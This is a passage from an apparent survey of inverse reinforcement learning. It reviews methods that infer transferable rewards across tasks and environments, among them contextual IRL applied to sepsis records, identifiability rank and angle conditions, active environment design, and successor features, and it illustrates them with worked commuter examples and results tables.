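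One compromise is to adjust the latent vector but not the network. *VISTA* (2026), a method for steering language models with a user's survey answers, first estimates the user's latent vector with an encoder. It then improves the estimate with 100 optimisation steps on that user's answers, because an encoder shared by everyone may be inaccurate for a particular person. This can correct the encoder's mistakes but can't help if no latent vector gives the right reward.

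### The cost of simulation

PEMIRL needs only one demonstration of a new task, but it first needs extensive training in simulation. Meta-training took about 32 million simulation steps for the maze (2 hours on one graphics processor) and 13.8 million for the ant (40 hours). Adversarial imitation with a context took almost as many steps, so most of the steps come from training a policy on many tasks, whether or not the method also learns a reusable reward.

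Using the inferred reward in a changed environment requires training a new agent, which took 5.4 million steps in the shifted maze and 18 million with the disabled ant. Training on the true reward was only slightly faster, at 4 million and 15 million steps. This much practice is feasible in a simulator but not on most physical robots.

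## New tasks without a training environment for each, from 2019

MandRIL and PEMIRL both need an environment for every training task, which researchers often can't provide. Hospital records, for example, show how doctors treated thousands of patients, but nobody can treat those patients again to see what a different drug would have done.

Methods published since 2019 replace the missing environments with other information, such as a description of each task, a person's answers to questions about single features, or demonstrations of related tasks. One method still requires practice in its training tasks, but it needs only two such tasks.

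### Rewards that depend on an observed context

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019) studied tasks that come with a known description, or context, such as a patient's age and weight. PEMIRL has to infer a latent context from a demonstration, but here the learner receives the context directly. Once it has learned how rewards depend on context, it needs no demonstration for a new patient.

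In the version with guarantees, the context c is a list of non-negative numbers that sum to one, and the reward of a state is

cᵀ W φ(s),

where φ lists the features of the state and W is a table of weights. Each row of W gives the reward weights for one extreme context, and every other context gets a mixture of the rows. The method looks for the W that minimises the average over contexts of

max over π of cᵀ W (μ_π − μ_E),

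where μ_π lists the expected discounted total of each feature under policy π, and μ_E lists the demonstrator's totals. This loss measures how much the best policy outscores the demonstrator under the inferred reward. It is zero when the demonstrator is optimal in every context. For any fixed policy the expression is linear in W, and a maximum of linear functions is convex, so the search can't get stuck in a poor local optimum as EM can.

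Each step takes one context, finds the best policy for the current reward, and moves row i of W by

step size × c_i × (μ_E − μ_π).

Suppose commuters choose between walking, which provides one unit of exercise, and a tram, which provides one unit of speed. The rows of W correspond to no luggage and a full load, and both start with weights of 0.2 on exercise and 0.6 on speed. A commuter with a quarter load has the context (0.75, 0.25) and walks, although the current reward favours the tram. With a step size of 0.4, the update raises the weights on exercise by 0.3 in the first row and 0.1 in the second, and lowers the weights on speed by the same amounts.

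| Luggage | Weight on exercise | Weight on speed | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.30 | Walk |
| Quarter load (demonstrated) | 0.45 | 0.35 | Walk |
| 40% load (new) | 0.42 | 0.38 | Walk |
| Full load | 0.30 | 0.50 | Tram |

A table of zeros would also have a loss of zero, so the main algorithm rescales W to length one after every step. The rescaling doesn't change the predicted choices. The excess loss shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps, even with a single trajectory per context.

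Belogolovsky and colleagues also adapted Amin and colleagues' ellipsoid algorithm to this problem. In a driving simulator where the context determined priorities, such as speed for an ambulance, the ellipsoid algorithm needed more demonstrations than the step-by-step methods, which can use each demonstration repeatedly. Ordinary IRL can also handle contexts by making them part of the state, but planning then has to cover every context at once. On a 12-state grid, the computing time grew with the number of contexts.

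The method still has to plan in every training context, so it needs each context's dynamics. It can estimate these from the recordings, which is why it suits hospital data.

### Treating sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition caused by infection, and doctors often treat it with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Belogolovsky and colleagues first built a simulator from hospital records and chose the true reward themselves. Their method performed well on new patients after relatively few training examples. A network trained to copy the demonstrated actions was almost perfect on the training patients but did poorly on new ones until it had much more data. The reward is easier to generalise than the policy because a small change in context changes the reward only slightly but can change which action is best.

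They then used 14,591 real treatment records, each covering at least 40 hours in four-hour steps. The context had seven entries, including age, weight and whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start. They grouped the changing measurements into 5,000 states, divided the vasopressor doses into five levels, and estimated separate dynamics for five groups of patients. The table shows how often each method's dose matched the doctors' choice for patients not used in training.

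| Method | Agreement with doctors |
|---|---|
| Contextual IRL, linear | 45.2% |
| Copying the doctors' actions | 73.1% |
| Contextual IRL, neural network | 83.7% |

The linear version, the only one with guarantees, did worst by far. The neural version's result is good evidence that it can predict doctors' choices, but weaker evidence that it found their goals. Its reward includes a patient-dependent bonus for each dose level, so it could predict well by learning the usual dose for each type of patient. In the simulator, policies earned nearly the maximum reward while matching relatively few of the demonstrated actions, so agreement with demonstrations is an imperfect guide to the value difference. Every method in the main comparison received the context, so the comparison doesn't show how much the context helped.

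Contexts have received more attention in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is known. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) approximates the dynamics and reward around a training context as linear and uses this to generate training data for nearby contexts. But *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes learning from varied kinds of context as unsolved.

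### Calibrated features

Context can change how much a feature matters without changing what a person values. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, give the example of a robot carrying things past a stove. The robot's distance from the stove matters when the stove is hot but not when it is off, though the owner cares equally about safety in both cases.

Their method replaces each base feature φ_i with a calibrated feature φ′_i, a small neural network that takes the base feature and the whole state as input. The reward is then

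Σ_i θ_i φ′_i(s),

where the weights θ represent the person's preferences and stay the same in every context.

For example, suppose a commuter gives speed a weight of 1 and shelter a weight of 2. A street has speed 1 and shelter 0.2, and an arcade has speed 0.5 and shelter 1. The calibrated shelter feature equals the base feature in rain but is 1 everywhere on dry days, when shelter makes no difference. On dry days the street scores 3 and the arcade 2.5, so the commuter takes the street. In rain the street scores 1.4 and the arcade 2.5, so the commuter takes the arcade. A second commuter who gives shelter a weight of only 0.5 can use the same calibrated feature and would take the street even in rain, when it scores 1.1 and the arcade 1.0.

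To learn a calibrated feature, the robot shows a person two states and asks which one better respects that feature, or whether they are equally good. Training maximises the probability of the person's answers, using the same exponential formula for comparisons as VPL. The robot then learns θ by asking which of two states the person prefers overall. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues note that demonstrations could replace the questions about overall preference, but they did not test this.

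They simulated a robot arm carrying a block, a cup or a utensil, with three features in each case. The comparison method trained a shared network on up to 50 different preferences. Both methods received the same number of questions in advance, 100 when one feature depended on context and 300 when all three did. With calibrated features, the robot needed a tenth as many further questions as the comparison method to reach the same accuracy on a new preference. After 5 to 10 questions its accuracy was up to 15% higher, though the advantage was smaller when all three features depended on context.

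The simulated users' rewards were weighted sums of calibrated features, so they suited the method. The learned features were still sometimes affected by the stove when it was off or by an empty cup's position. The questions used random states, which rarely included these extreme cases. The tests also measured how often the learned reward ranked two states correctly, not how well a robot would act on it.

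In a study, 12 participants rated the calibrated features as closer to their preferences than the base features after only 25 questions per feature. Ratings levelled off between 50 and 100 questions. However, participants disagreed about the calibration. Six broadly agreed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and the other six had five different views. A calibrated feature can therefore serve one person in many tasks, but it may not suit someone else.

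### Abstract states shared by several tasks

People can't always name the relevant features. In *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States*, Gui and Doshi (2025) try to find features that several tasks share. For example, two four-legged robots with different legs disabled move their legs differently, but their bodies move forwards in much the same way. A reward based on body movement should therefore also work for a robot with other legs disabled.

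Their method trains four kinds of network together:

1. A shared encoder turns each state into a short list of numbers z, the abstract state.
2. A separate decoder for each training task tries to reconstruct the original state from z. The encoder and decoders form a variational autoencoder, which also keeps the distribution of z close to a standard normal distribution.
3. A discriminator scores abstract states so that the demonstrator's score is as far above the learner's as possible, with a limit on how sharply the score can change.
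4. A reward network R(z) learns to rise and fall with the discriminator's score.

The learner practises in each training task with the current reward, and the cycle repeats. The method therefore needs an environment for each training task, but most experiments used only two training tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each. The new task needs an environment but no demonstrations. Gui and Doshi used the learned reward to train new agents in the new task, then compared them with agents from three methods that don't use abstract states.

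| New task | Best of the other methods | Abstract reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner, no leg disabled | 4,513 | 5,835 | 6,420 |
| Four-legged robot, legs 1 and 3 disabled | 2,585 | 2,918 | 3,369 |
| Four-legged robot, legs 0 and 2 disabled | 2,618 | 3,157 | 3,591 |
| Robot arm scratching an itch, trained on feeding | −10.1 | −3.8 | −1.2 |

Rewards learned from both disabled runners led to a return of 5,835 on the healthy one, compared with 3,159 and 3,352 for rewards learned from only one of them. Removing the autoencoder reduced the healthy runner's return to 1,084 but had little effect on the training tasks. The encoder was most sensitive to forward speed, which is a sensible basis for a running reward.

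The results depend heavily on the settings. When Gui and Doshi halved the penalty that limits the discriminator, the runner's return fell to 3,989, below the best competing method, which used its default settings. The scratching result also required an extra reward for reaching the itch. Without it, the abstract reward scored −20.1, slightly worse than the best competing method's −19.6.

Gui and Doshi's theorem requires experts to have similar distributions over abstract states in the training tasks and the new task, and the learner to match the experts in the training tasks. If the distances between these pairs of distributions are at most αε and (1 − α)ε, then by the triangle inequality the learner's distribution in the training task is within ε of the expert's in the new task. They define a reward as transferable when this bound holds. But the definition doesn't involve the policy that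 an agent would learn in the new task, so the theorem doesn't limit the value difference there. They also found that experts' distributions were closer in abstract states than in the original ones, for example 0.55 compared with 2.10. This is weak support, since halving every number in z would also halve the distance.

### Related demonstrations and practice in one environment

Liu and Zhang's method uses recordings of related tasks but doesn't need those tasks' environments. It also needs a few demonstrations of the new task, and it practises only in the new task's environment. The method's reward has two parts.

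The shared discriminator d receives a demonstration and a state-action pair, and estimates whether the pair is expert behaviour for the demonstrated task. In training, pairs from the same task are positive examples, while pairs from other tasks and from the learner's own attempts are negative. The related recordings contain objects in many positions, so the discriminator can learn to recognise good actions in arrangements missing from the few new demonstrations.

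The proximity function p(s) estimates how many steps a state is from expert behaviour. Despite its name, a higher value means further away. Training makes p as large as possible for the states the learner visits, subject to two limits:

p(s) = 0 for expert states, and p(s) ≤ p(s′) + ζ for every observed step from s to s′.

Suppose a commuter has left the usual route and has learned from practice that street A leads to B and B leads back to the route. The limits allow p to be at most ζ at B and 2ζ at A, and maximising p reaches both values. If the commuter later finds a shortcut from A to the route, p(A) falls to ζ. So p measures the shortest known way back. States that the discriminator classifies as expert behaviour with high confidence also count as part of the route.

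The full reward for a step is

d(s,a) + λ(p(s) − p(s′)).

With the paper's values of λ = 100 and ζ = 0.001, each step towards expert behaviour earns 0.1 and each step away loses 0.1. Going in a circle earns nothing overall from this part of the reward, as with potential shaping.

The reward needs both the discriminator and the proximity function. Far from expert behaviour, the discriminator scores every action similarly low, so the learner gets little indication of which way to go. The proximity function gives a direction, but without the discriminator it only leads the learner back to the few demonstrated states, even when the objects have moved. The full reward did better than either part in the tasks where Liu and Zhang compared them. Removing the related demonstrations usually reduced performance to about the level of the proximity function alone, so these demonstrations helped mainly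 through the discriminator.

They tested the method on nine simulated tasks, with 200 demonstrations of each related task. The table shows success rates for six of the nine.

| New task | Demonstrations | Strongest other method | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 2 | 96.0% | 94.1% |
| Opening a door | 2 | 50.2% | 97.0% |
| Opening a drawer | 5 | 66.4% | 94.1% |
| Locking a door | 10 | 52.0% | 57.6% |
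| Stacking blocks | 25 | 25.9% | 61.6% |
| Pulling a lever | 25 | 52.2% | 93.2% |

The average success rate over all nine tasks was 81.2%. This is 24.7 percentage points higher than the average from picking the best of nine other methods for each task, and about 40 points higher than the best single method. The advantage in locking a door is uncertain because results varied widely between runs. PEMIRL scored only 11.0%, partly because it had to spread a fixed amount of training over many tasks. The other methods also started from a policy that copied the demonstrations, which PEMIRL's design did not allow.

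In block stacking, success improved when the number of related tasks rose from two to four, but not when it rose from four to eight. With 200 demonstrations of the new task, the method no longer had a clear advantage.

Practice in the new environment still took millions of steps. Liu and Zhang also acknowledge that the reward can't train a new policy from scratch, because it is learned alongside the first policy. Glazer and colleagues found the same weakness in adversarial IRL trained on a single task. The results are therefore strong evidence that the method can learn a task from few demonstrations, but not that it recovers a reusable reward.

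### What each method needs

| Method | Needed beforehand | Needed for a new task |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual IRL | Demonstrations in many contexts, known features, dynamics for each context | Its context and dynamics |
| Calibrated features | Named features, up to about 100 answers for each | Answers about overall preferences |
| Abstract states | Demonstrations and environments for at least two tasks | An environment, sometimes a reward for reaching the goal |
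| Shared discriminator and proximity | Demonstrations of related tasks by the same robot | 2 to 25 demonstrations and an environment |

These requirements determine what happens when a new task has a feature the learner has never seen. If a city introduced a congestion charge, contextual IRL would fail because its reward is a function of a fixed list of features that doesn't include the charge. Even if the list had included it, the learner couldn't infer its weight from recordings in which the charge was always zero.

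An abstract reward would probably fail too, because nothing in training would have led the encoder to represent the charge. Gui and Doshi tested a similar case with the four-legged robot. Leg 0 was disabled in both training tasks but was the only working leg in the new one. The return was 152, compared with 1,655 for an expert. The three other methods also failed, with returns between 131 and 169. Retraining the encoder on one demonstration of the new task raised the return to 1,397.

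Liu and Zhang's method might work if the new demonstrations showed drivers avoiding the charge. The proximity function would then guide the agent back to their routes, but the discriminator could still reward driving through the charging zone, as drivers did in the older recordings. The experiments did not test this.

Calibrated features suit this case best because a designer can add a feature for the charge without retraining the others. But someone must first recognise that the charge matters and define the feature, and the commuter must then answer new questions about it.

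## When several environments pin down the reward, from 2021

A reward that explains behaviour in one environment can fail in another. Most of the methods so far deal with this by testing the reward in a new environment, but since 2021 researchers have also worked out when it is guaranteed to transfer. They consider several demonstrators who pursue the same reward under different dynamics, each following a soft-optimal policy. They then ask whether these policies determine the reward well enough to predict what a soft-optimal demonstrator would do under new dynamics.

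Amin and colleagues had shown that a learner who can build any environment can find a reward that depends only on the state. Cao and colleagues asked what a learner can infer when nobody designed the environments for this purpose and the reward may also depend on the action.

### Two environments, one reward

As in the commuter example, every reward that fits a soft-optimal policy π in a single known environment has the form

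r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′).

Any value function v fits the policy, because a choice depends on the sum of the immediate reward and the value of what follows, and the policy doesn't determine how to divide that sum between the two.

A second environment provides a second formula, with its own policy, dynamics and value function. Since the reward is the same, the two formulas must agree for every state and action. With |S| states and |A| actions, this gives |S| × |A| equations for 2|S| unknown values.

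For example, suppose a person is at home or in the office, and decides each hour whether to stay or travel. The reward is 1 for an hour that starts in the office and 0 for an hour that starts at home, whatever the person does. We set λ to 1 and γ to 0.5. In the first environment, every trip succeeds. In the second, half the trips fail and leave the person where they started. A soft-optimal person makes the better choice (travelling from home or staying in the office) 62% of the time in the first environment and 58% in the second.

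Apart from a constant, each record leaves one number undetermined, the value of being in the office minus the value of being at home. This number is x in the first environment and y in the second. The table sets the reward for staying at home to zero.

| Action | Reward if all trains run | Reward if half of trips fail | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Travel from home | 0.5 − 0.5x | 0.33 − 0.25y | 0 |
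| Stay in the office | 0.5 + 0.5x | 0.33 + 0.5y | 1 |
| Travel from the office | x | 0.75y | 1 |

The two middle columns agree only when x = 1 and y = 1.33, which gives the true reward.

With the first environment alone, x = 0 would fit just as well, although it gives a reward of 0.5 for travelling from home.

Cao and colleagues proved that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they are "value-distinguishing". This means that the equation

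v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s,a) v₁(s′) = v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s,a) v₂(s′)

holds for all states and actions only when v₁ or v₂ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts this in terms of potential shaping. The reward remains ambiguous if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can turn it into the same new reward.

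The dynamics don't have to differ if the discount factors do. Comparing a patient person with an impatient one in the same town helps to separate immediate rewards from later ones. A deadline can have a similar effect. Cao and colleagues showed that one environment can be enough if the reward stays the same at every step, the observer knows the reward for the final state, and the demonstrator's policy changes as the deadline approaches. In the example with reliable trains, two decisions are enough. The last one reflects only immediate preferences, so comparing it with the first shows how much the person values being in each place.

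### A condition that researchers can check

The value-distinguishing condition is hard to check directly. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a test on a matrix. For each action a, they write the block

( I − γ₁T₁ₐ | I − γ₂T₂ₐ ),

where I is the identity matrix and T₁ₐ contains the probabilities of moving between states under action a in the first environment. They then stack the blocks for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the rank of the result, which is its number of independent columns, is 2|S| − 1.

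| Action | v₁(home) | v₁(office) | v₂(home) | v₂(office) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Travel from home | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Stay in the office | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Travel from the office | −0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

In this matrix for the two-state example, the last column equals the sum of the first two minus the third. This is the only linear relation among the columns, so the rank is 3, as the condition requires. The missing fourth dimension corresponds to adding a constant to every reward, which no behaviour can reveal.

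Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and every pair passed the test. A pair of 100-cell grids that differed only in how often a move went astray also passed. The demonstrations can also all come from one person whose environment changes over time, provided that the reward stays the same and the person adapts to each change.

However, some rewards remain ambiguous with any number of demonstrators. This happens when the state includes an exogenous variable, which the demonstrator's actions don't affect. For example, a commuter may enjoy sunny days but can't affect the weather, so this enjoyment never influences their choices. The ambiguity starts to matter if the commuter is offered a job in a sunnier city, because their choice may then depend on how much they enjoy the sun.

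Knowing which features the reward depends on can help. Rolland and colleagues used a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity varies randomly. With 400 states, the matrix needed a rank of 799 but had a rank of only 552. They then assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. A larger matrix that included these features had the full rank of 803, and the method recovered the three weights exactly.

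Predicting behaviour in one new environment requires less than identifying the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues proved that every reward consistent with the observed environments leads to the right policy in the new one if and only if observing a demonstrator there would not narrow down the reward any further. Another rank condition tests whether this holds. The firm's environment satisfied this condition even without the features. The two observed environments had productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, and the inferred reward still predicted behaviour when the standard deviation was 0.6. In a grid where wind pushes the agent, the reward was never identifiable, but demonstrators from four different wind patterns were enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern.

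### Why the rank is not enough

These results assume that the observer knows each policy exactly. Suppose that, when the trains are unreliable, the observer records the better choice 54% of the time instead of 58%, both at home and in the office. An error of this size is common with 100 recorded decisions in each place. The equations then give x = 2, and the inferred rewards are 0 for staying at home, −0.5 for travelling from home, 1.5 for staying in the office and 2 for travelling from it. The person seems to dislike leaving home and to enjoy leaving the office. The equations still have a solution, so the observer gets no sign of the error.

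*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives a more extreme case with two states, one worth 1 and the other 0. In the first environment, the worthless state comes next with probability 0.75 whatever the demonstrator does. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in the worthless state raises it by a small amount β. Because actions have little or no effect on the next state, both demonstrators choose almost at random. A reward with the signs reversed fits the first demonstrator's behavior exactly and the second's with an error proportional to β. The two environments pass the rank test for every β above zero. But in a new environment where actions do affect the next state, a policy trained on the reversed reward loses 4.81, on a scale where earning 1 at every step would add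 up to 10.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the rank with an angle. The reward changes that can't be detected in one environment form a flat space, such as a line or a plane. If two environments have nearly parallel spaces, a large change to the reward can be almost undetectable in both. Principal angles extend the angle between two lines to spaces of higher dimension. The smallest principal angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward can't be detected in any environment. The relevant angle is the second smallest, which is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds.

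In the train example, each space is a line once we ignore constants. The table pairs the reliable trains with four possible second environments. If the inferred reward is within distance e of fitting each environment, its distance from the true reward is at most e divided by the sine of half the angle between the two lines.

| Trips that succeed in the second environment | Rank (3 needed) | Second angle | Largest multiple of the error |
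|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 0° | No limit |
| 90% | 3 | 1.2° | 94 |
| 50% | 3 | 8.1° | 14 |
| 0% | 3 | 26.6° | 4.4 |

The last three rows have the same rank, but their possible errors differ by a factor of more than 20. The best environment to pair with a reliable railway is one where no trains run. Trying to travel there achieves nothing, so the person's choices reveal only their immediate preferences.

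To turn this into a guarantee, suppose the inferred reward makes each demonstrator's policy suboptimal by at most ε. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved that the loss in any new environment is then at most

C ε / sin²(α/2),

where α is the second angle and C depends on the environment's size, the discount factor and the temperature. The loss is a value difference that includes the bonus for randomness. For the standard entropy bonus, their formula for C grows exponentially as the temperature falls, so the bound is too loose to say how many demonstrations a real problem needs.

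The angle was still a good guide in the experiments, where two demonstrators crossed a 6×6 grid, one in a north wind and the other in an east wind. Stronger winds made the environments more different and increased the angle, and the inferred rewards became more accurate. They also worked better in a south wind and in a grid where each action moved the agent in a different direction. But learning the rewards took many demonstrations. The experiments used between 1,000 and 1,000,000 per demonstrator, and accuracy kept improving as the number grew.

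One demonstrator can still support predictions in similar environments. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bounded the loss in a new environment using the largest principal angle between that environment and the observed one, which is small when their dynamics are close. The reward learned with reliable trains should therefore work reasonably well when 10% of trips fail. A second demonstrator in a similar environment adds little information about the reward, and preparing for very different dynamics requires a demonstrator in an environment less like the first.

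### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

A researcher who can easily change the environment, for example by moving objects in a robotics laboratory, can choose where the next demonstration takes place. Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis did this in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). As Villin and colleagues describe it, the method picks environments where the current reward estimate is expected to perform worst. It learned more transferable rewards from fewer demonstrations than it would have with random environments, but this isn't guaranteed. Choosing each environment also takes a lot of computation, since the number of planning problems grows with both the number of rounds and the number of candidate environments.

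Villin and colleagues choose from a fixed set of environments by estimating how much each would reveal. The reward is θ · φ(s,a), where φ lists known features. For environment P, the information matrix is

H_P = η E[A(τ) A(τ)ᵀ],

where η is the inverse temperature and the average is over the demonstrator's trajectories τ. The vector A(τ) adds up how much each choice changed the expected feature totals, compared with the average over the actions the demonstrator might have taken. It leaves out changes due to luck, such as a cancelled train. If a change to the reward weights never affects behaviour in P, the matrix assigns it zero information.

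The information from successive demonstrations sums to H. The gain from another visit to P is the largest eigenvalue of H^(−1/2) H_P H^(−1/2), which measures the information P would add relative to what the learner already has. Suppose a route planner must learn a person's weights on speed and quiet. A demonstration in town X gives 4 units of information about speed, one in Y gives 3 units about speed, and one in Z gives 1 unit about quiet. The planner has already visited each town once.

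| Next visit | Total for speed | Total for quiet | Gain from X | Gain from Y | Gain from Z | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 1.00 | Z |
| Second | 7 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.50 | X |
| Third | 11 | 2 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.50 | Z |

The planner never returns to Y because X always provides more of the information that Y provides. Visiting the towns in turn would waste a third of the demonstrations on Y.

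The information matrix depends on the true reward, which the learner doesn't know. The method therefore begins with a warm-up phase that visits every environment in turn. It then switches to the active rule, calculating each environment's gain from the current reward estimate and visiting the environment with the largest gain.

After the warm-up, the largest loss in any available environment shrinks as 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, where n is the number of rounds. The reward error shrinks more slowly, roughly as 1/√n, but the loss depends on its square. The number of available environments affects the length of the warm-up but not the rate at which the loss shrinks. An environment outside the set can have an additional loss from parts of the reward that no available environment reveals. More demonstrations can't reduce this additional loss.

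### What the experiments found

Villin and colleagues first used sets of ten random environments, each with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations. The table shows the largest loss over 1,000 new environments, multiplied by 100. All pairs of environments differed to a similar degree in the uniform sets, while the uneven sets included some environments that were much more unusual than others.

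| Method | Trained on uniform sets | Trained on uneven sets |
|---|---|---|
| Active rule from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active rule | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design (2024) | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying actions from one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

Choosing environments carefully helped most when they differed in what they revealed, and it did not help when they all revealed the same information. IRL in a single environment did worse than copying the demonstrator's actions, so inferring a reward does not guarantee better transfer than imitation.

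The second test used sets of up to 100 small mazes with three goals of different value. When the active rule chose the mazes from the start, 20 demonstrations gave reward estimates as good as those from 100 demonstrations when the learner visited the mazes in turn, which is the reported fivefold reduction in demonstrations. The learner often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A soft-optimal demonstrator wanders at random there, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally valuable. Choosing all the mazes in advance did worse than visiting them in turn, so the learner needed to update its choices as it went.

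The fivefold saving came from the version without the warm-up, but the guarantee applies only after a warm-up. The warm-up never helped in these experiments, and using a third of the demonstrations for it increased the loss by about 15% in the uneven sets. The theory also requires a far longer warm-up, of more than a million demonstrations under the paper's settings for the random environments, which include 100-step demonstrations and an inverse temperature of 20. The experiments are good evidence for the active rule in small environments, but they don't test the theorem.

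### What the guarantees assume

All these guarantees assume that demonstrators are soft-optimal. Rolland and colleagues showed that the bonus for randomness need not be entropy, as long as it satisfies a similar mathematical condition. Some such bonus is necessary because a demonstrator who never errs reveals which action is best but not by how much. The guarantees also assume that the observer knows the dynamics. If the observer has only estimated them, the matrix must pass the rank test by a margin that Rolland and colleagues give.

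A wrong temperature is harmless if it is wrong by the same factor in every environment, since this only rescales the reward. The error matters if people are more careful in some environments than in others. In the train example, a person who is twice as random when the trains are unreliable makes the better choice there 54% of the time. An observer who assumes the same temperature in both environments infers the same wrong reward as before, and this time more data would not correct it.

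Villin and colleagues also consider misspecified demonstrators, who act soft-optimally for a slightly wrong reward. They include people who misunderstand the task a little or whose temperature differs from the assumed one. The loss in each environment then increases in proportion to the demonstrator's own loss, which grows with the square of the mismatch when the temperature is wrong. No number of demonstrations removes this added loss. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour reach a similar conclusion for their method.

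This extension covers only very small mistakes. With the same settings and a reward vector of length 1, the proof allows the assumed temperature to be wrong by up to about 0.0005%. The method may tolerate larger errors in practice, but the experiments used demonstrators with exactly the assumed temperature. The proof also requires that the same wrong reward explain a demonstrator's behaviour in every environment. But someone who overestimates how often trains run may act as if pursuing a different reward in each town.

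The assumption that the features are known matters less in the experiments, where every state and action had its own feature, so any reward could be represented. In larger problems the learner would need a shorter list of features. If that list omitted something important, the inferred reward would be wrong in ways the guarantees don't cover.

Many tasks in one environment cannot replace several environments, because each new task adds its own unknown reward. A shared prior can only make some candidate rewards more plausible than others.

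Even knowing exactly how the tasks differ doesn't help. Suppose the person with reliable trains receives a known bonus for being at home on some days and in the office on others, in addition to the standing reward we want to infer. The first day's choices determine the standing reward up to the free number x. Under any other bonus, the person would make the same choices whatever the value of x, because potential shaping never changes behaviour while the dynamics and discount factor stay the same. Observing a thousand days with different bonuses would therefore leave x as uncertain as it was after the first day. A few weeks of cancelled trains would begin to narrow it down, because they change the dynamics.

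## Many rewards from a few shared basis functions, from 2021

A transport planner may have records of thousands of commuters, each of whom uses only a small part of the same network. Fitting a separate reward to each commuter takes a separate computation every time and leaves gaps in the reward wherever that person hasn't been.

Several methods since 2021 assume that people's rewards differ only in how they weight a few shared basis functions. These methods learn the functions from everyone's data, so each person's data only have to determine a few weights. ELIRL, which learns sparse codes task by task, relies on a similar assumption but, unlike them, needs a list of features in advance.

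### Successor features

The idea comes from ordinary reinforcement learning. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) considered an agent whose reward changes between tasks while the dynamics stay the same. They wrote the reward as φ(s,a) · w, where φ lists features of a step and w gives their weights. For example, when an animal goes from thirsty to hungry, the features of water and food stay the same and only the weights change.

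The successor features ψ(s,a) are the expected discounted totals of φ after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Because value is a discounted total of rewards, it follows that

Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a) · w.

In the original commuter example, suppose walking provides 1 unit of exercise, driving 1 unit of comfort and the train 4 units of comfort. With a discount factor of 0.5, the successor features (exercise, comfort) are (1, 2) for walking and (0, 1) for driving. A commuter with weights of 0 on exercise and 1 on comfort values walking at 2 and driving at 1, as before. For a commuter who dislikes exercise and has weights of −2 and 1, the same successor features give values of 0 for walking and 1 for driving, with no new planning.

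It is this simple because the commuter has no further choices after leaving home. In general, successor features describe one policy, and a different policy may be best under new weights. Barreto and colleagues therefore evaluate several stored policies with the new weights and, in each state, take the action with the highest value under any of them. They proved that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored one if the successor features are exact.

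### Features learned from demonstrations

Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, ran this calculation backwards to infer rewards. Their method, inverse temporal difference learning, receives demonstrations labelled by demonstrator but without rewards. It learns one feature function φ for everyone, plus successor features ψ_k and weights w_k for each demonstrator k. Training alternates between two steps:

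1. Adjust ψ_k and w_k so that a policy proportional to exp(ψ_k(s,a) · w_k) predicts demonstrator k's actions.
2. Adjust φ and ψ_k so that φ(s,a) = ψ_k(s,a) − γψ_k(s′,a′) for every recorded step and the one after it.

For the commuter's walk to the station, the second equation gives (1, 2) − 0.5 × (0, 4) = (1, 0), which is the one unit of exercise. The reward for demonstrator k is then φ · w_k. As usual, this reward may include potential shaping.

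Filos and colleagues trained new agents on the inferred rewards in three simulated environments: merging at a roundabout, collecting coloured coins and playing a fruit-collecting video game. A score of 1 means the new agent performed as well as one trained on the true reward.

| Method | Roundabout | Coins | Fruit game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the demonstrated actions | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Soft Q imitation | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
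| Adversarial imitation | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| Inverse temporal difference learning | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

The roundabout and coin results are good evidence that the rewards can train a new agent in the original environment. The fruit game shows no advantage over copying.

PsiPhi-learning combines this method with an agent that practises its own task, and uses the agent's experience to improve the shared features. This raised accuracy in predicting other drivers' actions at the roundabout to about 95%, compared with just over 80% for copying. In the coin environment, the agent adapted to new combinations of liked and disliked colours after one episode, while an imitation method needed 100. But the agent observed its own rewards during that episode, so this result is more about reinforcement learning than IRL.

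The method is hard to use with thousands of demonstrators, mainly because each one needs a separate set of successor features. The amount of training therefore grows in proportion to the number of demonstrators.

### Features learned by practice

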